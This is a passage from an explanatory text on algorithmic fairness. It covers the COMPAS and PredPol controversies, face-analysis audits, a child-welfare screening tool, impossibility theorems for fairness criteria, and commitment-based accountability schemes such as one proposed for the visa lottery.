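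Northpointe, which sold COMPAS and was later renamed equivant, answered with a 37-page critique. In *Response to ProPublica*, a statement on its website, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its main argument was that COMPAS came close to predictive parity (the last row of the table), meaning that flagged defendants in both groups were about equally likely to be arrested again. It also accused the reporters of ignoring base rates. In the reporters' own table, 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants were arrested again.

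The reporters replied point by point in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*. Northpointe had objected that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positive rates. But when the reporters counted only high scores, the gap widened, and Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a high score. On base rates, the reporters pointed to a regression that adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and later arrests, in which Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to receive a medium or high score.

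The first answer is convincing. The regression resolves less of the dispute than ProPublica suggested, because it compares people with the same later record, as a false positive rate does, while Northpointe was comparing people with the same score. The fictional lender faced the same problem. Researchers soon proved that no imperfect score can meet both sides' fairness criteria when base rates differ.

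Both sides also used arrests as a proxy for crimes. If the police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, some of the flags that look correct in the table reflect policing. The scores also do not show how judges used them, so the investigation could not establish how many people stayed in jail because of a flag.

### Predictive policing in Oakland

Arrests and police reports are an especially poor guide to drug crime, because officers mostly find it where they look for it. Kristian Lum, who sat on FAT/ML's programme committee in 2016, and William Isaac studied what happens when software learns from such records. Their article *To predict and serve?* (2016) examined PredPol, a program that recommends where police should patrol. Its mathematics comes from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in its area, as a tremor raises the chance of aftershocks,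 and the effect fades with time.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on 2010 drug crime reports from Oakland, California, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. For a comparison that did not rely on police data, they built a synthetic population of the city and used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Police had recorded 609 incidents in one area and 7 in another, a ratio of 87 to 1, while estimated daily drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

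One objection is that people do not necessarily use drugs where they live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, answered in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 percent of the incidents concerned possession, and that dealing is less likely to happen near home. It added that a second part of the study did not depend on the estimates. In that part, the researchers assumed that officers would find some extra crime wherever the software sent them, and the software recommended those places more and more.

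PredPol defended its software by saying that it uses no data on race. That defence is weak, because location can stand in for race, as Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini had shown with postcodes in 2008. The Markup (2021) made a better criticism of the study: it involved no predictions that PredPol had issued to a police force. The study showed what the algorithm would do with Oakland's records, so it did not establish what any department did.

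Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out why the loop occurs. Three of the five authors had helped to organise FAT/ML, and Friedler spoke on the subject in Halifax. Their model has one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of balls in two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every morning someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the other neighbourhood go unrecorded because the officer is not there to see them.

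Here is how an invented first week might go if neighbourhoods A and B have the same amount of crime and start with five records each.

| Day | Chance of a patrol in A | Officer goes to | Finds a crime? | Records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | Yes | A 6, B 5 |
| 2 | 55% | A | Yes | A 7, B 5 |
| 3 | 58% | B | No | A 7, B 5 |
| 4 | 58% | A | Yes | A 8, B 5 |
| 5 | 62% | A | No | A 8, B 5 |

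A now looks more dangerous than B only because of chance, and the officer will spend more time there. A different week could have favoured B. The proportions settle down in the long run, but at a random level that depends on the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If past patrols left 80 records in A and 20 in B, A's final share will average 80 percent, and further patrols will not correct this even though the two neighbourhoods are identical.

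When the crime rates differ, the result is worse. Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent. If B has a share *x* of the balls, its share of the new ones will be, on average,

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)).

From an even start, B receives 52.4 percent of the new balls, which is exactly its share of the crime. But once B holds 52.4 percent of the balls, it receives 54.8 percent of the new ones, and once it holds 54.8 percent, it receives 57.1 percent. B always receives a larger share of the new balls than it already holds, so its share rises past 52.4 percent and keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that the officer eventually goes only to B.

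The researchers tested the model on Lum and Isaac's data for the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Residents' calls to the police reduce the problem because they come in regardless of where officers are patrolling. When the researchers gave calls and patrol discoveries equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear.

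The proposed remedy is to discard some of the records. If officers spend 90 percent of their time in neighbourhood A and 10 percent in neighbourhood B, the department ignores 90 percent of the crimes they find in A and 10 percent of those they find in B. If they find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, the department keeps nine from each, which is right if the neighbourhoods are alike. A department could filter the records before they enter PredPol, without changing PredPol itself. In 300 simulated years of patrols, the filtered version stayed around the correct split, although rather noisily.

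The remedy assumes, generously, that officers in a neighbourhood find crime in proportion to how much there is. If they stop people more readily in one place than in another, filtering by patrol time will not correct for it, and the researchers admitted that their solution might then fail. The feedback loop should also matter less for a crime like burglary, which victims usually report themselves.

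### Gender Shades

Researchers studying COMPAS and PredPol had difficulty finding out what had really happened. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) chose a task in which the right answer was much easier to establish. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label photographs of faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so one of the programs they tested was her employer's.

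Buolamwini and Gebru could not use existing collections of test photographs for their comparison, because about 80 percent of the people in one and 86 percent in another had lighter skin. Instead, they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. The researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the others as darker, and ran the photographs through the programs in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of faces that each program got wrong.

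| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A customer who saw only the last column would have thought these programs fairly good. In Montreal, Hanna Wallach had warned about this sort of average. Reporting one figure for women and another for darker-skinned people would also have hidden part of the problem. Face++ was wrong about 16.5 percent of darker faces, but nearly all of those errors were on women's faces.

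The African photographs tended to be of lower quality, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. Error rates there were 24 to 36 percent for darker-skinned women and below 2 percent for lighter-skinned men. This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, although only 91 of the 437 South Africans had lighter skin. The test could not show why the programs failed. The cause might be darker skin itself, or face shapes or hairstyles that go along with it and were rare in the training photographs, which the companies had not described.

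Buolamwini and Gebru tested how accurately software guessed a person's sex, not whether it could recognise who the person was. They used only two categories, as the companies did. Their pictures were posed official portraits, and they expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Errors on darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates for darker women of 31 and 22.5 percent. The contrast suggests that being named publicly led the companies to improve, but does not quite prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, and a company that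 knows which photographs an auditor uses can improve its results on those photographs in particular. People at the new conference would also dispute whether more accurate face analysis was a gain at all.

### The Allegheny child welfare hotline

A program can perform well in a test like this and still have a different effect once people use it. The best early evidence of this came from members of a team that built and evaluated such a program. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016 they have also seen a score from 1 to 20, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) described the tool's first year.

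The hotline had problems before it adopted the tool. Staff had dismissed 52 percent of reports, and 53 percent of the children in those reports were the subject of another within two years. Checking every relative's history with the county could take hours, so staff did it inconsistently. The tool uses records of welfare, jail, probation and mental health services to estimate the chance that, if the county investigates, it will remove the child from home within two years. The designers chose removal partly because hotline staff do not decide it. If the tool predicted something the staff controlled, their reactions to the score could make its predictions come true, as patrols do in the urn model.

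The researchers reported two mistakes in their own first test of the tool. They had put some children in the training data and their siblings in the test data, which made the test too easy because siblings often have the same outcome. They had also chosen the tool's 71 variables using all the data, including the test data. Both mistakes made the tool look more accurate than it was, and the researchers discovered this only after the county had started using it.

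They then checked a close copy of the tool on 14,417 records that had not been used to build it. Among children with the top score of 20, the county had removed about 50 percent of the Black children and 30 percent of the white children. The tool therefore overestimated the risk to white children relative to Black children, the opposite of what many critics feared. However, officials and judges decide which children to remove. If they removed Black children too readily, their decisions would explain part of the tool's apparent underestimate of the risk to Black children.

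The most useful finding was that staff often departed from the score. A score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation that only a supervisor could cancel, and supervisors cancelled nearly one in four. Over 11,157 reports, decisions followed the staff's own assessment of risk much more closely than they followed the score. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that fairness is a property of the whole process, not just the model. An audit of the software alone would have missed the overrides. They were not necessarily mistakes, since a caller may describe an emergency that appears in no county record, and the tool had no information from the call.

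The researchers also lacked outcomes for many of the children whose cases hotline staff had dismissed. They had trained and tested the tool on cases that staff chose to investigate, although it was meant to help with every case. This gap was smaller in ProPublica's comparison, because the reporters could look for new arrests after release regardless of a defendant's score.

Later researchers disagree about whether the tool or the staff made decisions at the hotline fairer. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the tool reduced racial disparities in which reports staff investigated. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, credited the workers. They could both be right, because staff who see a score may treat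 families more equally than staff who don't, and their decisions may also be more equal than decisions based on the score alone. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had worked on the tool, which is a reason to want independent confirmation of the 2023 finding.

### Access and independence

The people with the best access to a system are often those with a stake in it. Datta and colleagues could run their tests from a browser without anyone's permission, but could not see the system's inner workings. The Allegheny team saw almost everything, but was judging its own work. Florida's records law helped ProPublica combine independence with unusually good access. Predictive policing had no equivalent, and The Markup blamed the scarcity of independent reviews on companies that had not released their raw data.

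ProPublica also published its data, so others could check it. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a serious mistake. The reporters had dropped people without two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but had kept some who had. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. It does change the share of flagged people who reoffended, the figure on which Northpointe based its defence. Others used the data to study questions the reporters had not pursued in depth. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), for example, tested how COMPAS treated Hispanic defendants. All such work is limited by its use of data from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, and by its reliance on arrests as an imperfect measure of crime.

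To show how a tool affects decisions, researchers need to compare similar cases in which officials did and did not see the score. Reanalyzing old scores is not enough. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) found such a comparison in a large American county, where a technical constraint in the child protection agency's software happened to limit access to a risk score. They described the evidence on how these systems affect everyday practice as limited, nearly ten years after Allegheny began using its tool.

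## Theorems about fair classification

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS largely because they compared different rates. Theorists in the FAT/ML community tried to define fairness precisely and then worked out which definitions a system can satisfy at once.

### Similar treatment for similar people

Dwork and colleagues put their 2011 rule, that similar people should receive similar treatment, into symbols. For every two people *x* and *y*,

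D(M(*x*), M(*y*)) ≤ d(*x*, *y*).

Here d(*x*, *y*) is the distance between the two people, M(*x*) is the system's probability of each outcome for person *x*, and D measures how much two people's probabilities differ. If the only outcomes are a loan and no loan, D is the difference between their probabilities of getting a loan.

The definition uses probabilities because a strict cut-off would violate it. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off have nearly identical records, but only the one above it would get the loan. A system that satisfies the definition has to decide partly at random near the cut-off, so that the chance of a loan falls gradually as applicants' records get weaker.

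A bank could satisfy the rule trivially by giving everyone the same chance. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the bank assign a loss to each possible decision and looked for the system with the lowest loss that still obeys the rule. This search is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

The rule also limits how much loan rates can differ between groups. If each member of group A can be paired with a member of group B so that the two people in a pair are 0.05 apart on average, the groups' loan rates can differ by at most five percentage points. If the groups are far apart, the rule allows a large gap, so whoever sets the distances also decides how much inequality between groups the system may produce.

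Dwork and colleagues wanted the distances to be public and open to revision. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) covers the case where a learning program has the distances for only a sample of pairs. No method can then guarantee fair treatment for every pair, so the paper proposes a weaker guarantee. This makes the rule easier to apply, but somebody still has to judge how similar the people in the sample are.

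### The four-fifths rule

The approach that Sorelle Friedler presented in Montreal avoids these distances and starts from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court stopped a company from choosing workers by intelligence tests and high school diplomas, which were closely correlated with race. The ruling gave rise to the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because of its effects. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned the "80% rule" into a formula. A set of hiring decisions has disparate impact if

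Pr(hired | minority) / Pr(hired | majority) ≤ 0.8.

Deleting the race column does not prevent this, as the 2008 work on postcodes had shown. Feldman and colleagues proposed to measure how much the other columns reveal about race by trying to predict race from them. They used the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for minority and majority applicants. Random guessing gives a rate of 50 percent.

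Suppose a program hires 40 percent of minority applicants and 50 percent of majority applicants, a ratio of exactly four-fifths. An outsider who sees only the decisions could guess that everyone hired belongs to the majority and everyone rejected to the minority. This would be wrong for 40 percent of the minority and 50 percent of the majority, which gives an average, or balanced error rate, of 45 percent. Any program that hires 40 percent of the minority and breaks the four-fifths rule would let an outsider do at least this well. If the best predictor of race from these data has a balanced error rate of 48 percent, no such program can exist for them. In general, the threshold for the balanced error rate is 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of minority applicants hired.

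The test has two weaknesses. If the predictor is poor, the test may pass data that a better predictor would show to be unsafe. The threshold also approaches 50 percent as β falls, which makes the test almost useless for an employer that hires very few minority applicants. Feldman and colleagues pointed out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority candidates it does not intend to hire.

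If the data fail, they proposed to repair them by giving the same score to people who rank equally within their own groups. In their invented example, women average 550 on a school test and men average 400, and the women's scores are more spread out. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 have the same rank within their groups, so both receive the midpoint, 625. The ranking within each sex stays the same, but the new scores no longer show who is a man and who is a woman. Texas does something similar when it admits the top ten percent of every high school to its state university.

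An employer worried about losing accuracy can make a partial repair. A halfway repair changes the woman's score to 687.5 and the man's to 562.5. Feldman and colleagues added that some loss of accuracy may be desirable if the program was accurately predicting discriminatory decisions. Their method repairs one column at a time, so several repaired columns together may still reveal a person's group. It also requires knowing each person's group and treating the groups differently, which may raise legal problems.

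Lawyers also objected to the formula. A small firm that hires three of four men and two of four women fails with a ratio of 0.67, though hiring one more woman would close the gap. A large firm that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women passes with 0.82, though chance could hardly explain the difference. According to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), the rule carries less weight in American law than tests of statistical significance, and a plaintiff must also show what caused the disparity, after which the employer may offer a defence.

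Feldman and colleagues had acknowledged much of this. They wrote that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that a business need can excuse disparate impact, and that their definition ignored statistical significance. The objection is therefore weaker against their method than against calling the ratio itself "disparate impact", a habit their paper encouraged.

### Equal error rates

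Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, criticised statistical parity, which they called demographic parity, because it can rule out even a perfect prediction. If a lender knew exactly who would repay, and a larger share of one group would, parity would force it to refuse some people in that group who would repay or to lend to some in the other who would default.

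They proposed to compare people who have the same actual outcome. Let Y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let Ŷ be 1 if the lender grants the loan. *Equalised odds* requires that

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = *y*, group A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = *y*, group B), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

In words, good borrowers have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, and so do future defaulters. *Equal opportunity* is a weaker condition that requires this only for good borrowers (*y* = 1). A perfect prediction always satisfies both conditions.

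The fictional lender introduced earlier fails both because it lends to 80 percent of good borrowers in group A but 95 percent in group B.

Hardt and colleagues showed how to correct a finished system without retraining it. If the system produces a score, the lender can achieve equal opportunity by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Equalised odds is harder because two rates have to match at once, and the lender may need to decide some cases at random. If our lender has only its flags, it can clear a random 4 percent of the flagged people in group B and flag a random 16 percent of the unflagged ones. Its false positive and false negative rates will then be 20 percent in both groups.

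This makes the lender's decisions worse for good borrowers in group B and helps no one in group A. Hardt and colleagues answer that equalised odds gives the lender a reason to collect better information about the group it predicts worst, because it can do no better overall than it does for that group and loses good customers as a result. The argument is plausible if such information exists and costs less than the lost business, but the theorem guarantees neither.

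Hardt and colleagues also identified a limit to their own definitions. One lender might use applicants' financial history and adjust the score by race because this improves its predictions. Another might use only income, which directly affects repayment but is unequally distributed between races. Most people would probably object more to the first. Hardt and colleagues constructed a case in which the scores, outcomes and groups have the same statistics for both lenders, so any test that uses only these three things must pass both or fail both. This limit also applies to ProPublica's comparison of error rates, and it helps explain why the 2018 workshop emphasised causes.

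### Why the definitions conflict

In 2016 several researchers independently found that equal error rates conflict with predictive parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gave the simplest version, which uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the chance that a flagged person has the outcome. Predictive parity requires the PPV to be the same in each group.

Suppose a classifier has a PPV of 80 percent and a false negative rate (FNR) of 20 percent on 1,000 applicants from group A, whose base rate *p* is 50 percent.

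1. The number who will default is 1,000 × *p*, or 500.
2. The lender misses 20 percent of them and correctly flags the other 400.
3. Those 400 make up 80 percent of everyone it flags. It therefore flags 500 people, of whom 100 would have repaid.
4. Since 500 people in the group would repay, the false positive rate (FPR) is 100 out of 500, or 20 percent.

The same steps in symbols give

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

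Group B also has 1,000 applicants and the same PPV and FNR, and differs only in its base rate, *p*, which is 20 percent. The lender correctly flags 160 of the group's 200 defaulters. Since 80 percent of the people it flags are defaulters, it flags 200 people in total, including 40 good borrowers. The false positive rate is 40 out of 800, or 5 percent.

The lender can equalise any two of the three rates, but the third will then differ. The table shows the results when it equalises two rates by randomly changing some of its flags.

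| The lender equalises | PPV in A and B | FPR in A and B | FNR in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% | 20%, 20% |
| FPR and FNR | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| PPV and FPR | 80%, 80% | 5%, 5% | 80%, 20% |

In the middle row, which satisfies equalised odds, a flagged person has an 80 percent chance of default in group A but only a 50 percent chance in group B. In the last row, the lender clears three-quarters of the flagged people in group A and misses 400 of that group's 500 defaulters.

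Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates could affect people. If a court used flags with the rates in the top row, and each flag added 12 months to a sentence, people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 2.4 extra months in group A and 0.6 in group B. She did not think this arithmetic settled what is fair, and called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

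Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30 percent have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
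- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

Call the average score *y* for people who have the outcome and *x* for those who do not. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate, so

(1 − *p*)*x* + *p**y* = *p*.

With a base rate of 50 percent, this becomes *x* + *y* = 1. With a base rate of 20 percent, it becomes 4*x* + *y* = 1. Both equations can hold only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so everyone who will default has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. A score that meets all three conditions must therefore be perfect, unless the base rates are equal.

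*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) points out that researchers on educational and employment tests had shown by the 1970s, decades before the workshops, that several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The debate over COMPAS gave the problem a new audience.

### When the conflict disappears

Both theorems assume unequal base rates and imperfect predictions. If the base rates are equal, even giving everyone the same score can meet Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions.

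Chouldechova's formula has another exception. Suppose the lender flags 80 percent of the people who will default in each group and no one else. PPV is then 100 percent and FPR is zero in both groups, although the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues' stricter conditions still fail, because about 17 percent of unflagged people default in group A and about 5 percent in group B.

The theorems apply to a loan officer's decisions as much as to a program's. They also take the base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, dropped this assumption for cases in which people decide how to act partly because of how an institution will classify them. The institution first equalises error rates by randomising, as Hardt and colleagues did, and then changes the rewards or penalties until both groups behave alike. The base rates become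 equal and the conflict disappears, but members of one group may be fined more for the same flag. This approach might suit tax compliance, where people can respond to penalties, but it would help less with loan defaults caused by job loss.

### Approximate fairness

The theorems concern exact equality, which few lenders or courts would demand. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal, though the practical importance of this result depends on how close "nearly" has to be.

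Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argued that the impossibility theorem often leaves plenty of room for approximate equality between groups. In their analysis and in experiments on five real datasets, they found many models that came close to equality on positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate, even when base rates differed moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) drew a similar conclusion and cited experiments on 18 datasets.

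Chouldechova's formula shows when this can work. If group A is unchanged and group B has a base rate of 40 percent, an FNR of 20 percent and a PPV of 76 percent, then group B's FPR is about 17 percent, and the two groups are within five percentage points of each other on all three measures. If group B's base rate is 20 percent, a five-point tolerance is not enough. Even with a PPV of 75 percent and an FNR of 15 percent, group B's FPR is only about 7 percent, compared with 20 percent in group A.

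A tolerance in percentage points can also hide large relative differences. False positive rates of 1 and 4 percent are three points apart, but innocent people in one group are four times as likely to be flagged. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) therefore measures unfairness by the ratio between groups and proves further impossibility results for this measure.

Smola and Smola calculated the exact price of approximate fairness for a different pair of criteria, statistical parity and equalised odds. For yes-or-no decisions, add the gap between the groups' flagging rates to the larger of the gaps in their error rates. The sum must be at least

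(difference in base rates) × (share of defaulters flagged − share of good borrowers flagged).

After our lender randomises to achieve equalised odds, it flags 80 percent of defaulters and 20 percent of good borrowers. The base rates are 30 points apart, so the minimum is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 points. The lender's error rates are the same for both groups, and it flags 50 percent of group A and 32 percent of group B, so it reaches exactly this minimum. If the base rates were 10 points apart, the minimum would be 6 points.

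The title of Smola and Smola's paper refers to another theorem: if two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass any finite list of fairness tests of a certain broad type and still fail some further test. That further test may not matter to anyone, since it may pick up a harmless difference between the groups. In their experiment with the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two well-chosen tests. They recommended choosing criteria to suit the setting, such as equal error rates in criminal justice and equal selection rates in hiring.

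Other theorists have made the tolerance part of the definition. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) looks for the predictions that change least while keeping any two groups' prediction distributions within a chosen distance of each other. A distance of zero gives strict parity. The method resembles Feldman and colleagues' partial repair, except that the user chooses the largest acceptable gap instead of how far to move the scores.

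### Who decides what is fair

By 2018 fairness had so many definitions that Mitchell, Potash and colleagues complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018). For example, Hardt and colleagues' equalised odds is the same as Chouldechova's "error rate balance" for yes-or-no decisions.

In *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, a tutorial at the first FAT* conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2018) welcomed the variety of fairness definitions. He argued that looking for the one true definition is a mistake because each definition carries its own values and technical work cannot settle a moral debate.

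A viewer's notes on the talk, also called *21 fairness definitions and their politics* (2019), list three reasons Narayanan gave for unequal base rates: faulty measurement, past prejudice and real differences between groups. The same formula applies in each case, but the sensible response depends on the reason. If the police record one group's offences more often, a court should first improve its data. But even perfect data would not remove the conflict for a lender if past discrimination left one group poorer.

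Another tutorial later that year, ICML's *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, warned, however, that nearly all the prominent definitions have subtle flaws that can cause serious harm if a designer uses them as a goal. One example is the lender that flags good borrowers at random to equalise its error rates. The two positions are compatible, because a rate can be worth knowing even if designers should not aim to equalise it.

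Skirpan and Gorelick had gone further in 2017, arguing that a system is fair only if its makers justify their definition of fairness for the setting and give the people affected a way to accept or reject it. They also separated three questions: whether it is fair to build the system at all, whether the technical approach is fair, and whether the results are fair. Researchers had mostly worked on the last two. Skirpan and Gorelick used the example of Facebook, which had classified teenagers by feelings such as being "insecure" or "worthless". Equal error rates for boys and girls would not have answered the objection that Facebook should not have been doing this.

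This account of what the theorems leave out is convincing, but it doesn't settle the lender's problem. Good borrowers in group A may want equal false positive rates, while those in group B stand to lose from them. Giving both groups a say will reveal the disagreement but not resolve it. Skirpan and Gorelick accepted this because they saw disagreement as a normal part of democracy and mainly objected to engineers deciding alone.

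*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gave the most detailed criticism. It described several "traps" that researchers fall into when they treat fairness as a property of software alone, and used the paper on disparate impact as an example of this problem. Two of its five authors, Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write that earlier paper.

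In the "framing trap", researchers leave out the people who use the software. A guarantee about racial disparity in a risk score, for example, assumes that judges follow the score, and it fails if they overrule the score more often for one group. The overrides at the Allegheny hotline show that this is a practical concern. In the "portability trap", researchers reuse a definition in a setting it does not suit. An employer screening applications may worry most about good candidates whom the software rejects, because an interview will catch the bad ones it lets through. In a criminal court, the greater worry may be people whom the software wrongly marks as dangerous.

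The "formalism trap" is to assume that a formula can capture the full meaning of fairness. Selbst and colleagues pointed out that the law is mainly about procedure. Firing a worker because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is the same. Likewise, failing the 80% rule only starts a legal argument. The employer can reply that its test is related to the job, and the worker can answer that a less discriminatory test would work as well.

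Selbst and colleagues did not want to abandon the mathematics, and they called most of the individual papers excellent on their own terms. They used the impossibility results to support their argument, since mathematics cannot determine which of the conflicting definitions to use. A formal measure can also serve a more limited purpose than certifying fairness. For example, our lender's unequal false positive rates give a rejected applicant in group A good reason to demand an explanation, though the lender may have a good one.

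## Technical and legal proposals for accountability and transparency

A rejected loan applicant may want to know why the lender's software refused them, and may doubt that the lender followed its own rules. People around FAT/ML worked on both problems. They measured little and mostly produced software designs, advice to developers and arguments about a new European law. A design can show that something is possible, but not whether agencies, companies and courts would adopt it.

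### Why publishing the code is not enough

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argued that making institutions publish their software is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Five of its seven authors had organised the first workshop in Montreal or spoken there, and two of them, Joshua Kroll and Ed Felten, had presented an early version of the idea.

Most people can't read code, and even experts often misjudge what a program will do. Reading the code helps even less with machine learning, because the code shows only how the software learns, and the decision rule comes from the data. Even someone who understood every line could not tell whether the institution had used that code in a particular case. Secrecy can also be legitimate. A tax authority that published its rule for choosing audits would help people cheat, and a lender's records contain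 other customers' financial information.

Kroll and colleagues were hardly more hopeful about outside audits. They thought that testing a system only by its inputs and outputs was the weakest method available. Their example was the study of Google's job advertisements, which found a difference but could not identify its cause.

They aimed instead for "procedural regularity", meaning that an institution announces rules and applies them consistently. Felten had earlier called a public algorithm accountable if a sceptical member of the public could verify a particular result afterwards, according to a quotation in the P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms*. This is narrower than the accountability FAT/ML's organisers wanted, which included reducing harm from decisions.

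### Commitments and proofs

The scheme of Kroll and colleagues combines two cryptographic tools. One is a *cryptographic commitment*. An agency runs a file, such as its decision rule, through a calculation that produces a short code and an opening key. It publishes the code and keeps the key. The code reveals nothing about the file, but the agency cannot later produce a different file that matches it. If the agency publishes the code in January, it can show a court in June that it has not changed the rule since.

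Until somebody opens the envelope, however, nobody can tell whether the agency used the rule inside. A *zero-knowledge proof* solves this by establishing a fact about hidden information without revealing the information. For each decision, the agency makes three commitments:

- A, to the decision rule
- B, to the person's data
- C, to the decision

The agency then publishes a proof, which anyone can check, that applying the rule in A to the data in B gives the decision in C. If the agency uses the same A for everyone, the public also knows that it applied the same rule to everyone.

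A toy example shows how to check a calculation on hidden numbers. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's points for income to the points for credit history. To seal a number *m*, the lender picks a random key *r*, calculates 2^*m* × 3^*r*, and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23.

| | Number | Key | Published remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income points | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Credit history points | 2 | 5 | 6 |
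| Total | 5 | 9 | 1 |

An outsider sees the remainders 4 and 6. Their product, 24, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The lender then reveals the total, 5, and the sum of the two keys, 9. The outsider calculates 2^5 × 3^9 and again gets a remainder of 1, which confirms the total. The outsider still doesn't know the separate numbers, because an applicant with 1 point for income (key 7) and 4 for credit history (key 2) would have produced the same remainders.

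With numbers this small, the lender could find that alternative too and use it to cheat. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find a second match. Kroll and colleagues also relied on more powerful proofs, which work for any program and can hide the rule as well as the data.

### The visa lottery

Their main example was the US State Department's lottery for 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. Some applicants suspect that officials rig it, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who think they secretly helped the United States. In the 2012 lottery, the department first announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management.

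Publishing the software would not settle these suspicions. The program appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would pick different winners. Applicants also do not want the public to know that they applied.

Under the scheme, the lottery would work like this:

1. Well before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its software in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
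2. It collects the applications and publishes a commitment to them.
3. It generates a random number, called a seed, in a way that no official controls, for example at a public ceremony. The software derives all its random choices from the seed, so the same seed always gives the same winners.
4. It announces the results, with a proof that the committed software produced them from the committed applications and the seed.
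5. If someone challenges the result, a court can order the department to open the commitments and can then repeat the draw.

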